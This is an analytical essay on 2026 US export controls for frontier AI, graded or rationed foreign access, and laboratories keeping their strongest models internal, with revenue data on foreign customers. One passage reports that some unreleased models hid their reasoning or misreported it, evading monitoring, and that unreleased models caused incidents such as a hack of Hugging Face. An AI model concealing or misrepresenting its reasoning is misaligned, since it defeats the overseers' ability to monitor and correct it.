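A government that promotes exports can still decide to block them, as Washington did in June 2026. Several American authors argue that such embargoes damage the lead they are meant to protect. When Washington cuts off foreign access to a model, every foreign government and business learns that it could lose service too. Some then look for suppliers that cannot cut them off, and the easiest to find are Chinese developers of open-weight models. American companies lose customers to these developers, which also gain influence.

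Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, saw frontier capability reaching other countries within days of the June order. The Chinese laboratory Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the day after the order and promoted it as free of borders. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Japan's Sakana advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser regard all three announcements as responses to the embargo. The marketing may have been a response, but training a model takes longer than a few days, so the developers must have started work before the order.

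Their figures on usage have the same problem. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models had less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of traffic among the top models in 2026. The article appeared less than three weeks after the order, so nearly all of that growth must have come before the order, for reasons such as low prices. OpenRouter's data also exclude customers who buy directly from Anthropic or through Amazon. The figures do show that buyers who want to leave American suppliers have alternatives, which is necessary for the argument to hold.

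Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, compares the June order with an earlier loss of foreign trust. He was acting commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked files on American surveillance. He recalls President Obama telling Americans that one programme did not apply to US citizens, which led people elsewhere to conclude that it applied to them. He writes that Europeans began looking for alternatives while he pressed the White House to consider the commercial damage. The administration eventually declassified many documents and added safeguards for foreigners, but the distrust lasted, and the EU's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for sending data to the United States.

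Kerry thinks the June embargo has similarly treated allies as adversaries. He counts some 46 countries putting public money into about 135 "sovereign AI" projects to gain more control over the technology. The Snowden case suggests that commercial damage can change American policy, but also that angry customers may stay for a long time, since Europe was still trying to reduce its dependence on American technology thirteen years later.

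It is less clear that losing customers would change Washington's policy. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, responded to the June order by saying that it is "never a good idea to have one option", as quoted in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. Leicht told Axios that Chinese models would be an attractive back-up for some purposes, but he thought no country, including China, was close enough to the United States in data centres or chip production to make the Trump administration reconsider. If he is right, foreign buyers can complain and switch to other models for some uses, but this would not deter Washington from another embargo.

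A July 2026 article in Lawfare gives a reason to expect American controls to be short-lived. Export controls now hurt the companies the United States relies on for its technological lead, and politicians find that hard to sustain, so policy swings between strict and lax. The 18-day embargo fits this pattern. But Anthropic also added a safeguard and promised officials earlier access to its models, so the government may have lifted the controls because it got what it wanted.

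Kerry, Graylin and Rosenwasser mainly give policy advice. Kerry wants Washington to work with the G7 and the international network of AI safety institutes on reviewing new models, including the most advanced. Graylin and Rosenwasser want Washington to keep American models open to the world and regulate them at home. They make a good case that embargoes are unwise, but governments sometimes adopt unwise policies, especially when officials fear an attack next month more than losing market share over ten years.

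### The argument from imitation

If Washington or a laboratory did withhold a capability, foreigners might still get it from someone else. The argument has four premises:

1. Once one laboratory has shown that something is possible, knowledge of how to do it spreads through published ideas, staff who change jobs, and distillation of the model's outputs.
2. Developers in other countries have enough chips and skilled people to use that knowledge.
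3. At least one of them sells or publishes the result.
4. The copy arrives while it is still worth having.

Withholding a capability therefore delays foreigners but does not exclude them. The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. A supporter of strict controls can accept that secrets leak and still think a delay of a year or two is very valuable.

Graylin and Rosenwasser make nearly all of this argument. They call the idea that one nation can keep an AI windfall for itself a mirage, because open models and falling prices spread the gains. They also cite estimates by the research group MacroPolo that more than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States trained abroad. The estimates show that many countries can produce such researchers, but they are weaker evidence that know-how flows back out of the United States, since these researchers came and stayed.

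Distillation requires access to a model's outputs. A Chinese developer may be able to collect these from a model on general sale, but if a laboratory uses a model only internally, imitators would have to rely on published research, departing staff and their own experiments, which would probably take longer.

Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that China narrowed the gap during three years of tightening American chip controls. They think the controls may even have helped, by forcing Chinese companies to build cheaper systems. They also note that Beijing has discouraged its laboratories from buying Nvidia's H200, which is better than the domestic chips available to them. But nobody knows how small the gap would be if China had been free to buy any chip it wanted. According to the Lawfare article, American chips helped Chinese developers get within a few months of Anthropic and OpenAI. The November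 rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models on such chips in overseas data centres, so past progress may be a poor guide to the next few years.

The third premise holds today because Chinese companies publish strong models for anyone to download. This helps them win users while they are behind, but a company that took the lead might prefer to charge for its best model or keep it within China. Countries without American access would then depend on a Chinese supplier's goodwill.

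A delay does the most harm in security work, because attackers get the equivalent model at the same time as defenders abroad. Suppose an American laboratory gives a new model for finding software flaws only to American organisations, and a Chinese developer publishes an equivalent eight months later. A bank in Nairobi can download the Chinese model that day, if it has the machines to run it, but so can criminals who want to rob the bank. An American bank will have had eight months to repair its systems before those criminals got the tool.

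Those who expect access to continue can reply that most countries are far from making full use of the models they already have. *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026) reports that a typical "power user" of OpenAI's products uses about seven times as much of their advanced reasoning as a typical user. Among more than 70 countries with high ChatGPT usage, some use three times as much per person as others, and wealth alone does not explain the difference. Vietnam and Pakistan are among the heaviest users of tools that carry out tasks on their own. Osborne runs OpenAI for Countries and has an interest in selling more of these products, but his figures make it reasonable to think that a country whose firms use older models well could gain more than one whose firms use the newest models for simple questions.

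How quickly foreign companies can match American models also affects how willing Americans are to sell them abroad. If a Chinese company can offer Kenya a near-equivalent six months after an American release, an American laboratory that refuses Kenyan customers gains little and may lose them permanently. If the nearest competitor were three years behind, Washington could keep the newest models for Americans and still achieve the aims of its export programme by selling older ones, because Kenya would have no better alternative.

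## The view that access to the best models will be rationed

In May 2026, a month before the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners, Carnegie Endowment fellow Anton Leicht predicted that most customers would soon get frontier models late and in limited amounts. In *Cut Off*, he disagreed with people, many of them in middle powers (countries with substantial economies but no frontier laboratory), who expect AI to become so plentiful that only skill in using it will matter. He agrees that companies gain from foreign customers, but thinks the danger of misuse and copying, the shortage of chips and the US government's interest in controlling access will increasingly outweigh that gain.

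### Why sellers may become choosy

A company cannot tell from payment details which customers would misuse a model that can find software flaws or help design a biological weapon. Leicht expects the company to give access first to defenders, then to customers it has checked, and perhaps to everybody only once a more capable model exists. Anthropic had just given Mythos to selected defenders. Some outsiders suspected a marketing stunt, but OpenAI then restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber, which reportedly had similar abilities, in the same way.

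Distillation adds a commercial motive for rationing access. Leicht puts followers such as China's DeepSeek six to nine months behind the frontier and attributes part of their success to distillation. If a cheap copy appears within six months, a laboratory has only that long to earn back its research spending, so it has reason to check customers more strictly and turn some away. In a post about AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic likewise says Chinese models are close to American ones because of large-scale distillation, talent and loopholes in chip controls.

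Safeguards have so far weakened this part of the argument. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale less than three months after the restricted Mythos Preview, as Axios noted. Fable 5 refuses requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, and gives worse answers about building advanced AI, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Anthropic could therefore keep nearly all its customers while refusing some of their requests. But the refusals also limit what those customers can do. Anthropic's own scientists used the unrestricted Mythos 5 to speed up protein design about tenfold, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. A drug company that can buy only Fable 5 may have to do without that help, whether or not it is in the United States.

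Competition also discourages laboratories from turning customers away. While few organisations could use Mythos, OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5, which became the second model, after Mythos, to complete a simulated attack on a corporate network in British government tests, according to the think tank ORF Middle East. In September OpenAI planned to offer GPT-6 Astra to paying subscribers and developers within about a week, despite the model's "critical" cybersecurity rating (Horne, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*). Business and Pro subscribers began to get it a day after launch (Hall, 2026, *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*). A laboratory that made its customers wait for months would probably have lost some of them to OpenAI.

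Even a trusted customer has to compete for chips. Microsoft can sell another software licence at almost no cost, but every answer from a frontier model takes up computing capacity that the laboratory could use for something else. Leicht does not expect greater efficiency to solve the problem. He argues that it may make today's Mythos very cheap next year, but that next year's best model will cost more to run than today's. He thinks that if capacity runs short, Washington may give American firms priority access to American models, much as supporters of the GAIN Act wanted to give them first refusal on American chips.

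### Access as a bargaining chip

Leicht expects that once officials control access to models for security reasons, they will use that control to win concessions on other matters. The Trump administration often links unrelated disputes. In an interview with the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, Leicht recalled that American negotiators had brought food safety standards into talks on a technology deal with Britain. A country that passed every security check could still lose access to a model over an unrelated dispute, such as one about its food rules.

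The US government did begin to decide who got models. In the spring it blocked Anthropic's plan to widen access to Mythos from about 50 organisations to 120, according to ORF Middle East, which expected the government to turn such emergency decisions into a lasting system. Officials said they intervened in 2026 because of national security and the supply of compute, so the prediction that they would use access to win trade concessions remains untested.

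The US government also backed down twice. It lifted the June controls after 18 days. In October it dropped its objection to early tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). These reversals are evidence that access is not steadily tightening, but both times foreigners had to wait for the government to change its mind.

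The June order was also unusually hard to sustain because it covered foreigners on Anthropic's own staff. *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (AI Frontiers, 2026) compares keeping it in force to telling the company to stop developing models. A future order that exempted those employees could last much longer.

### The order in which customers get a model

Leicht combines these pressures into a sequence of releases. American security agencies get a new model first. They may delay its release, use it to protect American systems or use it against adversaries. They then hand it back to the laboratory, which releases it to trusted defenders, mostly American firms with perhaps a few foreign ones. Firms that pass strict identity and security checks get it next. Everyone else can use it only through products such as chatbots and coding tools, which limit what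 they can do with it. The model reaches everyone in some form within a few months, but access becomes practically unlimited only when the next generation is already going through the same stages.

Early access for the US government soon became official policy, though it is voluntary. Leicht's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* says the executive order of 2 June gives the government up to 30 days with a model before its public release. RUSI points out that the threshold for which models qualify is classified, so outsiders cannot check the choice. Leicht also cites media reports that the National Security Agency, the American electronic spying agency, may already have used Mythos for attacks. Britain has had some early access too, since its institute tested Fable 5's safeguards before the model's launch.

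The laboratories also gave trusted defenders access before the public, as Leicht predicted, but foreign defenders waited longer than he seems to have expected. He thought defenders might deal with cybersecurity risks quickly and need a few more weeks for dangers from biology or autonomous agents. Most foreign members of Glasswing waited about two months for Mythos Preview, and ENISA waited up to three months for Mythos 5. Anthropic opened Mythos 5.1 to vetted individuals and organisations through its trusted access programs, but at launch only American ones were eligible.

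For models on general sale, Leicht's prediction about everyone else was wrong. Developers could connect their own software to Fable 5.1 as soon as it launched, and the public waited thirteen days for GPT-5.6, not months. His prediction fits the restricted abilities better. Claude Security, a product for all of Anthropic's enterprise customers, draws on Mythos 5.1's capabilities. Most of those customers cannot use the model directly and get its help only for the tasks Anthropic has built into the product.

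In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht notes that by late May a handful of American firms had a two-month head start with Mythos, and he thinks delays for future models could be at least as long. General releases such as Fable 5.1 have reached foreign customers much sooner.

### Why defenders might need a head start

There is a good security argument for rationing. Defenders and criminals can use the same model to find software flaws. Mythos, for example, found vulnerabilities in OpenBSD, an operating system, that experts had missed for 27 years. But defenders have more work to do once a flaw is found. A software company has to confirm the flaw, then write and test a repair, and every hospital and bank that uses the software has to install it. A criminal needs only one hospital that has not installed the repair. If both get the model on the same day, the criminal may have the advantage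 for weeks or months. If defenders get it first, they can start by repairing the most widely used software.

Attackers already use commercially available models. RUSI cites Anthropic's account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used one, with its own software around it, to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets in late 2025. Some foreign regulators also feared a wide release of stronger models. Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA, warned that uncontrolled availability of models like Mythos would be a "systemic risk". Germany's central bank called for European access to Mythos. The two positions are compatible, since Europeans can want such a model kept from the public but available to their own banks for defense.

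Stan reported that the White House wants to secure American systems first. Government networks and power grids are obvious targets, and each additional organisation with the model gives attackers another place to steal access to it or learn about unrepaired flaws. Officials also worry about links with China. Leicht's interviewer at 80,000 Hours cited a Wired report that the June order was partly a response to Anthropic giving Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that the administration alleged had Chinese ties.

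These reasons are a better case for giving defenders access before the public than for giving Americans access before allies. A German power company faces some of the same attackers as an American one, and a hacked foreign supplier can give those attackers a way into American networks. Keeping a model from Britain's testers also leaves fewer skilled people looking for jailbreaks before release. Leicht suspects that security agencies also have a less defensive motive. An agency that keeps undisclosed flaws for its own operations would want to know which of them a new model can find, so it can use them before anyone repairs them.

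RUSI accepts that there are reasonable arguments for graded release, but it is more concerned about who sets the levels of access, whether they publish their criteria, and what an excluded organisation can do about it. A European bank that fails a secret test cannot correct a mistake in its file or improve its defences to meet the standard.

### Export-grade intelligence

Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (September 2026) makes the related forecast that Washington will keep promoting American AI abroad while holding back the best of it. It predicts that models below the frontier will be sold widely, while the most capable systems will come in different versions for different countries. Some versions would be weaker, arrive later or be monitored more closely, and the supplier could change or withdraw any of them after the sale. Countries would be sorted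 by how capable a model they could use, much as the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule sorted them into tiers for buying advanced chips.

Close allies such as Japan, Britain and Australia, and a smaller group of European states, would negotiate for better models, shorter delays and firmer guarantees. Other partners would get more limited versions and less notice before losing them. Chicago Policy Review recommends that Washington agree on the rules with its allies soon, including what protection allies have against sudden withdrawal. In return, they would adopt common cybersecurity standards, report incidents and limit who else could use the technology.

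Suppose an engineering firm in Norway wants to use a new American model that is ready in March. The forecasts predict different things for it:

- In a complete cut-off, the firm cannot use the model at all and has to keep working with an older or non-American one.
- In Leicht's sequence, it can use the model after a few months through a chatbot or coding tool with tight limits. It gets practically full access once the next generation is on its way.
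- Under graded exports, it can buy the model in March or soon after, but only in the export version. An American rival may have a better version for as long as both are on sale, unless Norway's government negotiates an upgrade.

A wait of a few months would disrupt the firm's plans more at first, but a permanently weaker version could do more harm over several years.

So far, the split between Fable and Mythos mainly separates vetted organisations from everyone else, though it looks like an early form of graded exports. Anthropic sells Fable in Norway with the same safeguards as in the United States, and most American firms cannot use Mythos either. Nationality mattered most for Mythos 5.1.

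There is less evidence for the predicted ranking of allies. Britain is among the allies the forecast ranks first, yet later in September the White House wanted British testers to wait, while ENISA was already testing Astra. Access seemed to depend at least as much on the company and the politics at the time as on a fixed ranking of allies.

### Leicht's reply and the published odds

In the 80,000 Hours interview, given while Fable 5 was still suspended, Leicht called the June order a "red herring" rather than evidence for his view, because Americans had lost the model too and foreigners were at no disadvantage. He worries more that Washington will allow a model throughout the American market but forbid it abroad. He thinks security concerns would be a weak excuse for such a ban, because a model that any American firm can buy without being vetted can't be very dangerous. He also thinks allies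 could often win exemptions.

He thinks access to a programme like Glasswing would be harder to secure. Foreign firms would have to meet security standards, probably set by the US government, covering both their computer systems and their ties to China. He is more hopeful about general sale here than in *Cut Off*, but he still wants countries to get equal access written into contracts.

Leicht also admits that a short delay may not matter much in some kinds of research. If a European company discovers a new material a few months after an American one, and both need 24 months to bring a product to market, the American lead is small. He expects delays to matter more as AI speeds up testing and manufacturing, because a company that starts each round of improvements earlier could keep extending its lead. He thinks the American lead could realistically be about twelve months.

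A June article in AI Frontiers was less pessimistic. It said that Washington was likely to restore access and that other models were good enough for most European work, apart from some cyberdefence. It also said that economic damage would build up only if the restrictions continued and the gap between American models and the alternatives widened a lot, and that neither seemed likely in the near term.

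In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, Winter-Levy and two Carnegie colleagues (2026) argue that the outlook for access depends on the speed of AI progress and on the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives. If progress is fast and the gap is large, they expect increasingly aggressive American restrictions. Allies might lobby for access for their government agencies, but the public would be largely shut out of the most powerful systems. Many American firms probably would be too, so the Norwegian company would be waiting alongside its local rivals and some of its American ones.

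Neither *Cut Off* nor Chicago Policy Review's article puts a probability on its forecast. Prediction markets did so for a much narrower question, giving a 57% chance on 20 June that Anthropic's suspended models would return by 1 July, according to Digital Applied (2026). Fable 5 came back on 1 July, but that estimate didn't cover whether Washington would restrict a later model in the same way.

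## The view that laboratories will keep their strongest models for themselves

Leicht expects the public to get each new model eventually, after government agencies and vetted firms do. Other writers think the laboratories will use their best models to build better ones and sell the public weaker ones. Engineers outside the laboratories would then fall behind the laboratories' own staff, whether they worked in Chicago or Oslo.

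The idea became widely known through *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional scenario in which a company called OpenBrain withholds one of its models from the public and focuses on using it for its own research. Kokotajlo and colleagues set the decisive events in 2027 because they thought it the most likely single year, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

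*Model access for third-parties*, an essay from late June 2026, guesses that public models will trail the best internal ones by three to six months. It gives perhaps a 10% chance that Mythos belongs to the last generation of models anyone can buy, but says laboratories will probably not widely sell AI that outperforms human researchers until they have built superintelligence. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel also expects the gap to grow unless governments intervene. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), he argues that the downsides of releasing a model will grow for the leading laboratory as the benefits shrink.

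### Why a model can be worth more in use than on sale

A frontier model can write code and run experiments for the people building its successor. If it shortens their work, the laboratory gets the next model sooner, and that model shortens the work again. Competitors don't get this help if the laboratory keeps the model to itself. In *Living One Model Ahead*, Liberty (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding tool Codex, as saying that Astra "was probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". He said it had made his team so much more productive that they brought some plans forward by six months.

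Suppose a laboratory releases every model three months after its staff start using it. The table gives the resulting gap between staff and customers in months of ordinary progress. One such month is what the laboratory achieved in a month before AI did much of the research. At twice the ordinary speed, the laboratory makes six months of ordinary progress during the delay, so customers are six months behind its staff. The last column shows how much the laboratory's lead would grow in a year over a rival still working at ordinary speed.

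| Speed of research | Customers' gap after a three-month delay | Lead gained in a year over a rival at ordinary speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 3.6 months | 2.4 months |
| 2 times | 6 months | 12 months |
| 5 times | 15 months | 48 months |

The customers' gap stays the same as long as the speed of research does. It grows when research accelerates, even if the laboratory doesn't lengthen its release delay. The last column probably exaggerates the lead, because rivals have their own models and can buy released ones. If those models let a rival work at 1.5 times the ordinary speed while the laboratory works at 2 times, the laboratory gains half a month of ordinary progress on the rival every month. The laboratory would lose some of that advantage if it sold the rival its better model.

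The speeds in the table refer to overall progress, which rises much more slowly than the productivity of individual researchers because experiments need chips and take time to run, however quickly someone writes the code. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that researchers would have to work about five times as fast for progress to double. It thinks the model used by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes several of the people behind *AI 2027*, implies a figure of about eight. To reach the speed in the bottom row of the table, AI would therefore have to do far more of the research than a fivefold gain in productivity suggests.

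*Model access for third-parties* uses the AI Futures Project's forecasts to show how the same delay in access could matter more over time. In June 2028, the best internal model would speed up software research 2.8 times, and a model three months older would speed it up about 2 times. By February 2029, the best internal model would speed it up 84 times and the older one 9 times. According to the essay, these numbers probably overstate the gap for outsiders, whose work may benefit less from AI than software research does. The forecasts are speculative, but they show why a laboratory might value three months of exclusive use much more in 2029 than it does now.

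### Other reasons to hold back

A laboratory has to do a lot of work before it can sell its best model. Patel mentions building classifiers, designing an interface, securing the model on cloud partners' computers and dealing with lawyers. Customers also want help with slides and animated videos, so the laboratory has to train the model in skills it does not need for research. This work takes staff and time away from the next model, and a laboratory with a long lead might decide that the sales are not worth the effort.

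Releasing a model also lets rivals try to distil it and exposes the company to lawsuits over what customers do with it. Patel thinks public anger could become another deterrent. If each release put another group of office workers out of a job, a company might fear new restrictions and prefer to continue its research in private.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that safety concerns have led staff at both companies to debate whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. Some staff thought the companies should stop training new ones altogether. The article draws on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, who said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Some of the most advanced models had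 hidden their reasoning or given misleading accounts of it, which makes them harder to monitor.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Mills also reports that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most serious incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Patel argues that a model too unreliable for the public is even less suitable for building its successor, because it could corrupt the next model's training or leave hidden weaknesses in the systems meant to contain it. A laboratory that accepted this argument would have to restrict its own use of the model as well as its customers'. However, laboratories have a commercial incentive to keep using a model they don't sell, because they could lose their lead if they stopped, in addition to the revenue they lose by withholding it from customers.

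### Reasons to release

Revenue is the most obvious reason for laboratories to keep selling their strongest models. A reader of *Model access for third-parties* asked how laboratories could keep their revenue growing exponentially without releasing better models. The reply was that existing models could bring in more money as more firms adopted them, and that laboratories could show new models privately to investors, seek government funding or enter other businesses. Patel adds that a laboratory might expect to earn much more in the long run by reaching superintelligence first. These alternatives suit a company that is already far ahead and has plenty of money, but they would be riskier for one that has to pay for its next data centre out of this year's sales.

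Competition discourages laboratories from withholding their strongest models mainly when rivals' models are about as good. A laboratory that is far ahead can release a model slightly better than its closest rival's and keep its stronger models for itself. How capable the publicly available models are therefore depends heavily on how good the second-best laboratory is.

Releasing a model also exposes it to millions of users, who find faults that the company's own testers miss. Patel thinks this helps laboratories improve their models' alignment, meaning how reliably the models do what people intend. A well-known model helps a company recruit, too, because many researchers want their work to reach people outside the company.

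A laboratory can also sell a model while blocking the kind of help that rivals want most. Some researchers who commented on *Model access for third-parties* said that Fable refused to answer questions about training AI, even tiny experimental models, although others had no such trouble. One commenter said that Apollo, an organisation that evaluates AI models, did not have a version without these restrictions. The restrictions would hamper a start-up trying to build its own frontier model but would hardly affect a hospital. Patel accepts that such refusals might be sensible. They weaken the case for keeping a model entirely private, because the laboratory can earn money from hospitals without giving rivals much help with their research.

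### How far ahead the laboratories' staff have been

The best data on internal models come from Anthropic. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, charted these models by the date most employees could use them. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* uses the chart to compare internal and public models day by day from late February to late September 2026. The internal models were ahead by an average of about 5 points on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, or 5.4 points after allowing for the weeks when Fable was unavailable. Points on this index do not translate directly into months.

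Most Anthropic employees had an early version of Mythos Preview by late February, about three and a half months before the public got its first model of that class, Fable 5, on 9 June. Fable 5 was, however, a better model than the one the staff had started with. Two months after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that it had a stronger model in-house, according to Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026). By late September its employees were using another, labelled Model 4. OpenAI's staff had Astra for some weeks before its release.

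Both companies have also published results from models that outsiders could not use. On 8 September, five days after launching Astra, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations for moving fluids. Liberty reports that the solution came from a model OpenAI called "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", with about 10,000 agents (copies of the model carrying out tasks) working at once. In November an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unsolved for more than 150 years. Mills adds that an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems.

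These results are strong evidence that the companies have better models in-house than on sale, but they do not show how long the companies will keep those models in-house. Some of the companies' advantage may come from using far more computing power. By mid-August, according to Liberty, OpenAI's research department used 3.1 days of agents' work for every day of human work, and its median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices. Over 250 working days, that would cost an outside firm more than $150,000 per researcher. A small company could therefore get much less out of the same model, even if it had access on the same day.

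### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

The gap will grow as the table describes only if AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, compared with under 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It measures how much of the work Claude led, so it does not show that research went 26% faster.

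METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October and concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. At that speed, a three-month delay leaves customers behind by six months of progress at the earlier pace. METR was very uncertain and said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

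According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated from Anthropic's benchmark scores that its models were improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. The benchmarks may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise steady progress. The acceleration is clear only when internal models are included, so a foreign government that followed public releases could easily have missed it.

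Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a report that Anthropic wrote in August. Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than double in the public version, but wrote in the private one that research might plausibly have more than doubled in speed. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the private figures.

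OpenAI has also reported faster research. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) says the company has built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Its researchers are writing code faster and running more experiments, but it expects overall progress to speed up by less, because research has many other possible bottlenecks. People still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

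The AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward sharply because of METR's findings. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

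These forecasts have changed a lot. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and in July they raised the estimate to roughly 75%. In August the group reported that its forecasts had hardly changed. The November revision rests mainly on one company's progress and on evidence that outsiders mostly cannot see. Several simpler calculations in the same update also point to 2027 or 2028, but most extend trends that are only months old. If the forecasts are right, the fivefold row of the table could become relevant within a year or two.

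### The releases of autumn 2026

So far the laboratories have kept releasing better models. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.2 Astra between early September and mid-November, and Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra as the top two models on its capabilities index. This suggests that either company would have lost ground to the other if it had held back its best public model.

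A laboratory could release a model every month and still be three months ahead of its customers each time, so frequent releases do not prove that the gap is small. But these releases are evidence against the idea that laboratories have already stopped selling their strongest generation. They fit better with a gap of a few months that is becoming more serious as research speeds up. The people who spoke to Mills were mostly worried about the next models, and OpenAI told her that new safety requirements could slow its releases. If releases became less frequent in 2027 while the companies kept reporting results from internal models, that would be much stronger evidence of hoarding.

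### What the gap means outside the United States

If a laboratory keeps its strongest model for itself, a Danish drug company and its American competitors both fall behind the laboratory, which could start designing drugs. The Danish company does not fall behind its American competitors for this reason alone, because they cannot use the model either. The gap also concentrates the most powerful technology in a few American companies that foreign voters and courts can influence very little. Some benefits would still cross borders, since anyone can read the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and a Dane could buy a medicine that an internal model had helped to discover.

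The gap becomes national if laboratories give some American organisations access first. *Model access for third-parties* gives the example of a special partnership in which Anthropic supplies a new model to Pfizer but does not sell it generally. The Danish company would then fall behind Pfizer, but so would most American drug companies. Mills reports that some people favour keeping frontier models inside the companies that develop them and giving outsiders their benefits through products for business or science. A laboratory that selected its customers could include the Danish company, but Washington would find it easier to influence a short list of partners than general sales to millions of people.

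The US government can already get early access to models through the voluntary previews introduced in June. Foreigners lose little if those previews last a few weeks and officials only test the model, but if agencies keep using models that the laboratories never release, the US government will have capabilities that no allied government can buy. Outsiders also find it hard to prepare for special access arrangements. *Model access for third-parties* notes that strong computer security seemed the most likely condition for special access until Anthropic chose its Glasswing partners for their role in critical infrastructure, and that nationality became an obstacle soon afterwards.

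Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a law that would stop a laboratory from using a new model to develop a more capable one for an initial 60 to 90 days. This would slow research without giving customers anything. Patel wants the laboratory to release the model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor, although the public version could have more safeguards. Brinton would go further and allow laboratories to use only publicly released models for their own research. Either Patel's or Brinton's rule would narrow the gap between the models laboratories use and those available to customers, both inside and outside the United States, unless Congress counted a release to Americans alone as a public release.

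## What foreign customers are worth when computing capacity is scarce

Washington could more easily restrict the best models to the United States if the laboratories did not need foreign customers. The best evidence on whether they do comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, and from press reports on its earlier drafts.

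### What customers abroad pay

About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a Chinese report on a draft IPO filing. That was about $1.5 billion. Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) puts the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 alone at $17 billion. If the foreign share had stayed the same, customers abroad would have paid about $5.7 billion of that.

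The true foreign share may be higher. Nearly half of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through Amazon, Google and other distributors, and two customers accounted for almost a quarter of its revenue. If one of those customers was an American software company whose European subscribers used Claude, Anthropic may have counted the revenue from their use as American. A ban on foreign users would put that revenue at risk too.

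OpenAI and Google publish nothing as useful. OpenAI is not a listed company, so it does not have to disclose its sales by country. Google's parent company, Alphabet, earns about half its revenue abroad, but most of that comes from advertising. Counting users would not help much, because someone on a free plan uses chips and pays nothing.

Foreign customers mostly pay for new models. *Anthropic 招股书数据拆解* (杨, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from models launched in roughly the previous six months. If Anthropic sold foreigners only older models, it would be offering them products that now earn less than a fifth of its revenue. Some customers would accept that, but others would consider OpenAI or Moonshot.

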